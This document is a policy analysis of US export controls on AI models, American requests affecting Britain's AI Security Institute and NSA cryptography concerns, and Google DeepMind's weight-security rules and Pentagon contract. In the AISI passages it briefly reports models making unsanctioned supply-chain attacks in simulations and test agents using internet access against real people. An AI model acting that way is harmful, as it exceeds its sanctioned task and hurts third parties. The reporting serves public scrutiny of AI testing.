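Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, according to S&P Global (2026). He said BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments.

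Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said they did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review licence applications, but BIS does not necessarily consult them before it sends an is-informed letter. Kessler may be right about section 744.22, but that does not settle the House members' question about the other power, because the Export Control Reform Act gives other departments a role in deciding what counts as an emerging technology.

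Kessler also made clear that BIS might do this again. When Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The executive order that created the scheme for showing models to officials made it voluntary, but developers who refuse may therefore face a penalty.

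### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Legion, a company in San Jose, California, that makes AI tools for lawyers, had built its product around Fable 5 and had developers working from Canada.

Legion asked the court to set the order aside. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). According to the Harvard essay, Legion also relied on a limit in US sanctions law that protects the exchange of "informational materials" such as books and films, arguing that a model and its answers qualify.

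A challenge like Legion's is difficult because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review. A company generally has to show that the government went beyond its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Showing that officials weighed the evidence badly is not enough.

Legion dropped its case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never decided whether a model is technology or whether using one is an export. Commerce can make the same claims in another letter, and the recipient will have no judgment from this case to cite against them.

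Short orders are hard to test in court. A company that loses a model wants it back within days, but a lawsuit can take months or years, so negotiating is usually the better choice. If the government then withdraws the order, the company has little reason to keep paying lawyers to contest it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would give BIS clearer authority over remote use. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to items alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The Senate had not passed it by 25 June, when the campaign group FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to do so.

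Critics of Lutnick's order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power he used, arguing that Congress would not need to add control over remote use if BIS already had it. The bill's Senate sponsors seem to agree at least that the law is unclear. The Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) justifies the bill partly on the grounds that the existing Act "does not explicitly address remote access".

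This is useful evidence but not decisive, because legislators sometimes propose a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and American courts tend to give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted. BIS's long record of telling companies that cloud services were not exports is better evidence, because it shows how the agency read its own rules before this dispute.

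The bill also might not settle whether the law covers access to AI models. Its sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips that they could not buy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly even for that purpose. A court might have to decide whether a law written for rented computers also applies to a chat with Fable 5.

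BIS's November 2026 rule avoids the problem for chips by controlling their supply to data centres. BIS therefore does not have to show that using the chips from another country is an export.

### A similar letter to Google

If BIS sent Google LLC a letter in the same terms about an unreleased Gemini model whose weights were kept in Iowa, the letter would cover much of Google DeepMind's London staff. It would also cover DeepMind Technologies Limited and Google UK Limited, because the EAR's definition of a foreign person includes companies incorporated outside the United States. Demis Hassabis, the lab's British co-founder, would need a licence unless he also had American citizenship or permanent residence.

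Having built the model would not exempt the researchers. They could keep using what they already knew about its design, but to continue training it they would need a system Google had been ordered to bar them from using.

How strong the American claim was would depend on her task:

| What a British researcher in London does | Strength of the US claim |
|---|---|
| Downloads the weights from Iowa | Strong, because a copy leaves the United States |
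| Reads the weights on the Iowa server from London | Strong, because the contents reach her abroad |
| Sends questions to the model through an internal tool | Disputed, as for a customer |
| Opens a copy that was already in London | Weak, because nothing crosses a border or goes to a new user |
| Opens weights that Google trained in Britain | Depends on whether the model contains enough controlled American technology or has another link to US rules |

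The earlier exemption for permanent employees from allied countries would not help with the first two tasks, because it covers only deemed reexports and a file in Iowa has not left the United States. For the tasks in the last two rows, Google has a legal argument for letting some work continue in London, particularly because in November 2026 BIS withdrew its claim over weights made with American-designed chips.

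Google might not use that argument. Wilful breaches of the Export Control Reform Act can carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and the executives at risk would mostly be in California. Google LLC would probably remove London researchers' permissions first, then ask its lawyers which ones it could safely restore.

Google could also apply an order to its staff more precisely than Anthropic could to its customers. Google has its employees' identity documents, so it could block foreign employees and let Americans continue. The London office would then lose the model while staff in Mountain View kept working on it. The section after next covers whether British equality law would allow Google to sort its London staff by nationality. Britain also has a blocking statute that can forbid companies to obey certain foreign orders, which a later section discusses.

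An order about an unreleased model might last longer than the one Anthropic received. The loss of Fable 5 was public within hours, and more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google, soon asked Lutnick to reverse it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. If Google quietly closed a research model to its London office, no customers would complain. The British government might not know about it, because the memorandum with Google DeepMind doesn't require the company to report such an order.

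Washington would probably avoid this. Excluding Google DeepMind's London staff could delay its American parent's most important AI project. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 ban after two weeks, though it kept most foreign organisations out. A future letter could include that exemption from the start.

BIS could also make the exemption conditional. It often attaches terms to licences for sharing technology with foreign staff, such as a list of approved people, separate storage or records of who opened a file. If Google needed a licence for London, BIS could ask for all of these at King's Cross without a treaty, a British law or a new American regulation. Google could refuse, but the researchers would then have no licensed access to the weights in Iowa.

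## American requests in 2026 to delay British testing and pause cryptography research

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had tested them. Later that year, newspapers reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, had asked both companies to pause some encryption research. Neither request had the legal force of the June order to Anthropic.

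Anthropic appears to have complied with the request about AISI, which the White House reportedly dropped in October. It is unclear whether the companies paused their cryptography research. There is no public evidence that either request restricted the work of the labs' own staff in London.

### What AISI tests, and on what terms

AISI tests what a new model could do if misused and whether its safeguards hold. In April 2026 it published results from a test in which an early version of Anthropic's Mythos attacked a simulated computer network. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

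They also look for harmful things a model does without being told to. In September the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks involve tampering with software that other people rely on.

Much of this work is possible after a model goes on sale, but it is more useful before release, when the developer can still fix a fault easily and the government can prepare for a new hacking technique before criminals have access to the model.

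All of this depends on the developers' agreement. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. US law can also cut off access. In June 2026, the export controls on Anthropic's models stopped AISI from using Mythos, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

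In August AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened its controls with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and resumed most of its work around 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The dispute over access therefore began while AISI was running only part of its normal programme.

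### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

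Anthropic did not explain its decision, but it announced at launch that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to others at home and abroad. The government was therefore already involved in deciding who could have the model, which may help explain the decision.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're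 American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

The official's account is hard to reconcile with the fact that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. They could both be true if US agencies had already finished testing that model, in which case the US government was asking only to test models before AISI did.

If AISI tested second, it could still miss the chance to examine a model before release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. By the time Politico published its report, AISI could have used all three as an ordinary customer, but it had apparently lost access before launch, and perhaps access to versions with fewer safeguards.

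### The October reversal, and Google's position

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind, and credited lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. Developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the White House, according to the Reuters story *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen, 2026). Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

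It is unclear whether the White House had also asked Google. Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters referred to developers "such as" those two, which could include others, and the official's remark about every frontier model would cover Gemini. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), summarising the Telegraph's report, describes AISI regaining access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which implies that it had lost access to Google's. This single second-hand account is weak evidence of a request to Google.

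If the US had asked Google to delay British testing, British researchers in King's Cross could have kept building Gemini while Google withheld it from British government testers a few miles away. Google's non-binding memorandum with the UK government would not have prevented this.

AISI did receive Gemini 4 Argon, and was evaluating it among other models when Narayan addressed Parliament in October. Narayan did not say when AISI had received the model or whether US agencies had seen it first. Google published its account of the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections on independent external testing.

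| Model | Released in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Around early September | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to selected partners | No, according to the Financial Times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Apparently not |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | AISI was evaluating it in October; the starting date is not public |

Access seems to have continued since then. On 2 December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presented findings from its pre-release testing of models, though some of those tests may predate the September dispute. The reported reversal does not settle whether US agencies still test models first. AISI is back roughly where it was in the summer, with access that depends on the companies' consent and the US government's tolerance.

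### Executive Order 14409

The executive order Trump signed on 2 June provides a basis for the idea that US agencies should see a model first. In May, he cancelled the signing of an earlier version because he thought it might slow American companies down. PBS reports that the earlier version proposed voluntary collaboration with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the final text, Executive Order 14409. It directs officials to set up a process with three main steps:

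1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that receive early access.

If AISI counts as a trusted partner, a developer following this process would let US agencies test the model before AISI. The September request would then do little more than apply the order. But the order does not mention foreign governments, and it describes early access as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which suggests power companies and banks more than a foreign government's testers.

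Developers can decline to take part. Under Section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers did not take part.

In practice the US government has pressed for full participation. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the scheme as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

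### Why companies take requests seriously

Section 5(a) of the order preserves every power agencies already had. The Commerce Department can therefore still send a developer a letter requiring an export licence, as it did in June. Section 3(c) prevents officials from using the order to make approval compulsory, but it gives a company no defence against a letter that relies on export law.

If Anthropic had decided in September to give AISI its next model despite the American request, Commerce could have responded with a letter requiring a licence for any transfer to AISI. To contest the letter, Anthropic might have had to risk criminal penalties and another shutdown like the one in June. The company lost some goodwill in London by complying with the request.

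Washington can also reward cooperation, because it helps choose the trusted partners. In July, ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. The administration had earlier asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. That is formally correct, but a company that wants a quick launch has good reason to keep officials happy.

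The US government can make a request more easily than an order, because officials need not identify a legal power, define which people or countries the request covers, or put anything in writing. A request is also harder to challenge in court. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress other people's speech but may not coerce them. A developer would have to show that the request was really a threat and that sharing a model with testers is a form of speech.

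A request is weak because nobody has to obey it. A company can interpret it narrowly, delay, or comply in one office and not another, and the government cannot punish the company, which has broken no rule.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. In 2026, AI models became good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in some encryption methods.

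In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials about unexpectedly fast progress in cryptography research. The companies had not broken the main forms of encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the labs to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs paused it.

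On 3 December, The New York Times had reported a more specific request, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Citing people familiar with the matter, the newspaper said that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

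By then the US government had issued two public warnings that did not quite agree. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) recounts. Both descriptions could be accurate if the danger is serious but some way off.

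Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer encryption standards that the US standards agency, NIST, has approved to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

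The companies also said that, to contain the findings, they had restricted access, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks.

They did not mention a pause, but they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That reads like public disagreement with the reported request, though a company could hold this view and still pause some of its work.

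On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Taken literally, that statement does not rule out the NSA having asked for a pause in one narrow field. The published evidence supports a request of some kind, but is not enough to say confidently what its terms were or how the companies responded.

### Whether the pause reached London

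Nothing published shows that the cryptography request affected anyone in London. Neither the press accounts nor the joint statement mentions British offices, foreign employees or nationality.

If the work moved to a small team coordinating with the NSA, British researchers might be hard to include. The team might need to see classified information, and US security clearances generally go only to American citizens. The companies' own restrictions could also keep British researchers out, even without a rule about nationality, if everyone with access worked in California.

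This would matter most for Google, because its London researchers have done much of its work on AI for mathematics. VandeHei lists Google among the companies that reported progress, but the New York Times named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the NSA's request. Google did not join the statement of 5 December.

An order would be easier to justify for cryptography research than it was for Anthropic's models. The American and British export control lists both cover tools designed to break encryption and the technology needed to develop them. A mathematical discovery could be covered if it were detailed enough for someone to build such a tool from it. A US exception lets American companies share most of this technology with their foreign subsidiaries and employees for internal use. The US Commerce Department could withdraw the exception from one company by letter, and its London staff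 would then need a licence.

The same entries also give Britain some authority. If researchers in King's Cross found a way to break a widely used cipher and sent it to Mountain View, they might need a British export licence, because the general licence that covers most dual-use exports to the United States appears to exclude code-breaking technology. They could argue that their work was basic scientific research, which is exempt, but that argument would weaken as they turned a theoretical result into a working attack. British officials could therefore have more legal control over a code-breaking method than over Gemini.

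British officials would first need to know about the findings. The joint statement describes reports only to the US government, and no British law requires a lab to tell GCHQ that it has found a weakness in encryption. GCHQ may well have learned of the findings from the NSA, its closest partner.

### Order of review, protectionism or weak access

The most charitable reading of the September request is that somebody has to test a dangerous model first, and the developer's home government is a reasonable choice. Each extra organisation with early access is another place a model or a newly discovered flaw could leak from. AISI's August incident gives this concern some support, although no US official is reported to have cited it and American developers had similar accidents.

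This reading holds only if AISI gets to test models before release, which apparently did not happen with the three models of 22 September. The two governments could also test at the same time, as they did with Fable 5's safeguards in June. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the handling of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His comparison leaves out the NSA, which VandeHei regards as the only federal agency able to test the best models thoroughly.

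Others saw a protectionist turn. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, described the loss of Mythos 5.1 as "just the start of what is to come". In his view, Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The official's remark about American companies and the restriction of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations both fit this view. But the EU's cyber security agency received the older Mythos 5 in September, and the White House reportedly reversed its request 17 days after it became public. A settled policy of keeping models in the US would probably have lasted longer.

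Protectionism does not explain the cryptography request well, because the NSA reportedly asked American companies to stop this work in the United States too, and its concern was theft and misuse. Butcher quotes Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, as telling the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to keep a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, it is rational to ask a lab not to make a dangerous discovery that it cannot protect, though the request does not improve the lab's security.

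The events most strongly support the view that voluntary access is fragile. AISI lost access to important models without any change in law, breach of contract or finding of wrongdoing. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

A British law could require developers to submit a model for testing before offering it in Britain. Such a law would have applied to Claude Opus 5.5, which went on general sale, but not to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations. Anthropic could have told the White House that it was legally obliged to show Opus 5.5 to AISI, and a request from the National Cyber Director could not have overridden that obligation. The White House would then have had to back down, persuade Anthropic to delay its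 British launch, or ask Commerce for an order that would have forced the company to break either American or British law.

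## How Google's own security rules and its Pentagon contract reach London staff

Google, rather than the UK or US government, sets the security rules that Google DeepMind researchers in London follow each day. It enforces them through computer permissions and staff policies. California and EU laws now require Google to have such rules, and these laws affect London because they apply to the developer wherever its staff work.

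British law mostly limits how Google can apply the rules to its employees, particularly when US law would require it to treat people differently based on nationality. British law doesn't give London staff or British officials a right to know how the US military uses Gemini under Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon.

### Capability thresholds and security levels

Google's main public commitments on guarding model weights are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026). The company tests its most advanced models for dangerous abilities and sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. For each threshold, it recommends a minimum level of security for the weights.

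The security levels come from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, and are ranked by the strongest attacker each should stop. Level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, and Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and Level 5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations. Google DeepMind added its own Level 2+, which strengthens Level 2 against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers.

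| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but these people are unlikely to be expert thieves |
| Give substantial help with high-impact cyber attacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but defenders can adapt |
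| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour when the stakes are high | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially | 3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models |
| Replace any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 | A thief could soon have far more dangerous models |

Google DeepMind recommends a surprisingly low minimum level of security for models that could help with cyber attacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but recommends a level designed for other attackers because stronger security would slow research. Foreign intelligence services are a main concern of the British agencies that advise labs, so a lab could meet Google's minimum and still be exposed to those services. Google DeepMind adds that its actual security may often exceed the minimum.

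Gemini 4 Argon probably did not require Level 3. In its October report on the model, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. They have no security level attached.

### Who decides

The framework leaves decisions about acceptable risk to "the appropriate governance function". It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems, but does not identify who carries them out or which company employs them. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab from California and reports to Sundar Pichai, so a serious disagreement would very probably end up in California.

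Those decision-makers can approve a model with less than the recommended security if they judge its protection adequate for another reason, for example because it matches what other developers give similar models. If every developer used that test, each could cite the others' weak security to justify its own.

Google DeepMind argues in its defence that its recommendations will have limited social value unless the whole field follows them. That is partly right, because a thief who fails at Google can try another lab. But it is a poor reason to give the field's best model only average protection.

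An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new Level 2+ but called the governance section thin. It found that the company still relied on its own judgment and had little accountability to outsiders.

The framework gives governments a small role. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with "appropriate government authorities". The framework does not name the British government or AISI, and it sets no deadline.

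### Where the weights are and who can copy them

The framework's Level 3 controls may include measures to prevent "unilateral access", so that no employee could open the weights alone. Level 4 may add measures to isolate the weights and strengthen data centres. The framework does not state which countries Gemini's weights are stored in or how many employees can copy them.

The first version, published in 2024, was more specific. At one security level, people outside the core research team could not access the raw model on their own authority. At a higher level, staff could use it only from hardened workstations that kept detailed logs. Version 3.1 instead refers readers to RAND's general security goals, so Google can change its methods more freely and outsiders have less to check.

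According to Google's general description of its infrastructure, access to an internal system depends on the employee's identity and device, and Google can also consider the network and country they connect from. Google can therefore control access from a distant office, and being in the King's Cross building is not enough on its own to get into a system.

A rule that staff may not open model weights alone would affect the working day in London. If the second person had to be in Mountain View, a London researcher who needed approval at 9 a.m. would be asking someone for whom it was 1 a.m.

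### Checking insiders under British law

A US jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI secrets from the company, so Google has reason to worry about its own staff. The framework's examples of Level 2+ measures include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks for people with sensitive access and a security team on call around the clock. Google DeepMind considers its existing background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now to guard against employees who might misuse a model's dangerous abilities.

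In London, Google's checks have to comply with British law. Data protection rules require an employer's monitoring to be proportionate, and staff should normally know about it. Google could quite easily justify logging every attempt to open a weights file, but it would have more trouble justifying the collection of everyone's private messages.

A British employer can ask for a basic criminal record check, which shows convictions that a person must still disclose by law. It cannot obtain government national security vetting for an ordinary research job, because vetting requires a sponsor and a link to government work. Google can therefore check an applicant for these convictions, but it has no right to find out whether MI5 has concerns about the applicant.

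### Duties from California, New York and Brussels

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliates, which almost certainly includes Google. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law makes no exception for staff abroad, so the protections Google describes must also apply in London.

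The California law does not set a minimum standard of security. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but it judges each developer against a framework the developer wrote. A company that lists measures it "may" use therefore makes few commitments it could be penalized for breaking.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If London researchers use an unreleased Gemini model, California may receive risk information that the British government has no right to demand.

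California's law covers theft less well. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the unauthorised copying of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If someone took an unreleased model from the London office without anyone being killed or injured, Google would not have to tell California. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to follow California's law closely but requires reports within 72 hours.

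The European Union's AI Act goes further. It applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Google has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act.

The code calls for much more detail about weights than Google's framework provides. Signatories should keep a secure register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the files and limit access to them. They should also run background checks on people who could read or change the weights. METR (2025), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example framework based on the code, with sections on security measures, independent assessors and who in the company is responsible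 for risk.

A copy of unreleased Gemini weights in London would therefore belong in Google's register, and the engineers with access to it would need checks. Under the code, Google would report any theft of the copy to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

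Because Britain has left the EU, Commission officials cannot search an office in King's Cross, but they can demand documents from Google and restrict a model's sale in the EU. Google therefore has a strong reason to apply the code in London, and the EU has come closer than Britain to setting a security standard for a London AI lab. When Google DeepMind raised its recommendation to Level 2+, it said it wanted to protect against non-state actors and insiders, which the code also tells developers to guard against. The framework does not give the code as the reason.

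### American nationality rules and the Equality Act

US export rules can require a company to withhold technology from people of certain nationalities, including in London, where sharing it with them can count as a "deemed reexport". Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race. An employer that treats someone less favourably because of nationality commits direct discrimination, even if it has a good business reason.

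An American order is not a general defence either. The Act excuses some discrimination by nationality when British legislation or a British minister requires it, but this exception does not cover orders from the US Commerce Department.

The Act also lets an employer require a characteristic such as nationality for certain work if the nature or context of the work demands it and the requirement is proportionate. Google might argue that it meets this test because only Americans could legally use the model. An employee could reply that Google had never applied for a licence that would have let her use it.

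The Act also permits proportionate steps to safeguard national security. A narrow restriction that British officials supported would fit this exception better than an order that shut British citizens out of a model they had helped build in London. How a tribunal would treat either argument is uncertain.

### How British defence companies handle the conflict

British defence companies have faced this problem for decades under the American arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Unlike the EAR, the ITAR count every citizenship that someone has held, not just the most recent. A British engineer born an Iranian citizen can therefore cause a licensing problem even if he gave up that citizenship years ago.

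Foreign companies used to ask the State Department to approve the nationalities of the people on a project and kept everyone else off it, which exposed them to discrimination claims at home. In 2011 the department introduced an exemption for employees with other nationalities. A company can use the exemption for a regular employee who holds a security clearance from the host government. It can also use it for one who has signed a confidentiality agreement and whom the company has screened for substantial contacts with embargoed countries, such as frequent travel or continuing business ties.

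This helps because the employer can ask everyone on a project the same questions and judge each person by their answers. Someone born in China is not excluded for that alone, while a colleague born in Leeds might be excluded for undisclosed dealings with a Chinese arms company. The questions may still disproportionately exclude people of Chinese origin. That could be indirect discrimination, which, unlike direct discrimination, an employer can justify by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

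In practice the employer also keeps controlled files in separate folders, records who opens them, and asks for American approval when someone falls outside the exemption. A newer exemption, introduced in 2024 under the AUKUS defence partnership with Australia, lets approved British companies receive many controlled items without individual licences. It also relies on security clearances rather than nationality alone.

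### What Google could do with a nationality order

Suppose BIS sends Google an order about an unreleased Gemini model. The order is like the one Anthropic received, but it clearly lets American employees in London use the model.

| What Google does in London | Does it obey the order? | Risk under the Equality Act |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks everyone except Americans | Yes | High, because it sorts staff by nationality |
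| Blocks everyone | Yes | Low, because it treats all nationalities alike |
| Screens each person for security risks and admits those who pass | Only if BIS grants a licence on those terms | Lower, if Google can justify the questions |
| Lets everyone continue | No | None |

Equality law could therefore lead Google to shut the model off for the whole London office, including Americans the US government was willing to trust. That would satisfy both countries' laws but make the order more damaging than intended. A licence that let Google screen individuals would be better for everyone, and defence companies have shown that this can work.

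An order aimed only at Chinese nationals would be harder for Google to handle. Google would not want to stop a whole team's work to avoid singling out one Chinese employee, but moving him off the project because of his nationality would very likely be direct discrimination unless a defence applied. He could bring a claim in an employment tribunal, which can award unlimited compensation for discrimination. But Google's American executives could face prison for wilfully breaking export law, so Google would probably move him, offer him other work on the same pay and try to settle any claim.

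### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its AI on classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, named Google as one of eight companies with such agreements. The department said the work would support lawful operations.

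The news site The Information reported that Google's Pentagon agreement allowed the use of its AI for any lawful government purpose. The BBC reported that the agreement also requires appropriate human oversight and control of any use for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection. These accounts are compatible, because a contract can allow all lawful uses and attach conditions to some of them. How much these conditions restrict the Pentagon depends largely on who decides whether oversight is "appropriate".

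Google already had a way to deliver the service. In May 2025 its cloud business announced that the Pentagon had authorised two Google systems for secret information, including an air-gapped appliance (one not connected to outside networks). EconoTimes reports that Google offered Gemini for both secret and top secret work.

This arrangement makes some of Google's safeguards harder to apply. The framework relies partly on monitoring how people use a model after release and responding to incidents. Google can look for signs that a customer is misusing Gemini on an ordinary service, but on an isolated military network it would normally need the customer's help to see how the model is being used.

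### Who can see the classified work

Most of Google DeepMind's British and European staff could not get the US security clearance needed for the classified part of the work, even if they had designed the model it used. In rare cases, the rules allow foreigners limited access to classified information, but not if it is top secret.

An American employee in London could hold a US security clearance but could not do classified work at her desk in King's Cross, because US rules forbid contractors to store classified information abroad except in places under US government control. She would have to use a suitable US government site or travel to the United States.

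The general-purpose Gemini model is not classified, so London researchers can keep improving it for ordinary customers. Google can then install a version on a military network, and most of the people who trained it cannot find out what it does there. If Google adapted a model specially for a weapon, the ITAR might cover the adaptation even if it was unclassified, and London staff might need US permission to work on it.

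British authorities have no better view of the Pentagon work. Google DeepMind's memorandum with the government does not mention it, and AISI's tests of a model do not show how a particular customer uses it. British officials could ask the US government, since the two countries have shared classified information under formal agreements for decades, but the US government would decide what to tell them. A parliamentary committee could question Google's British managers, who might not know the answer or might break American law by giving it.

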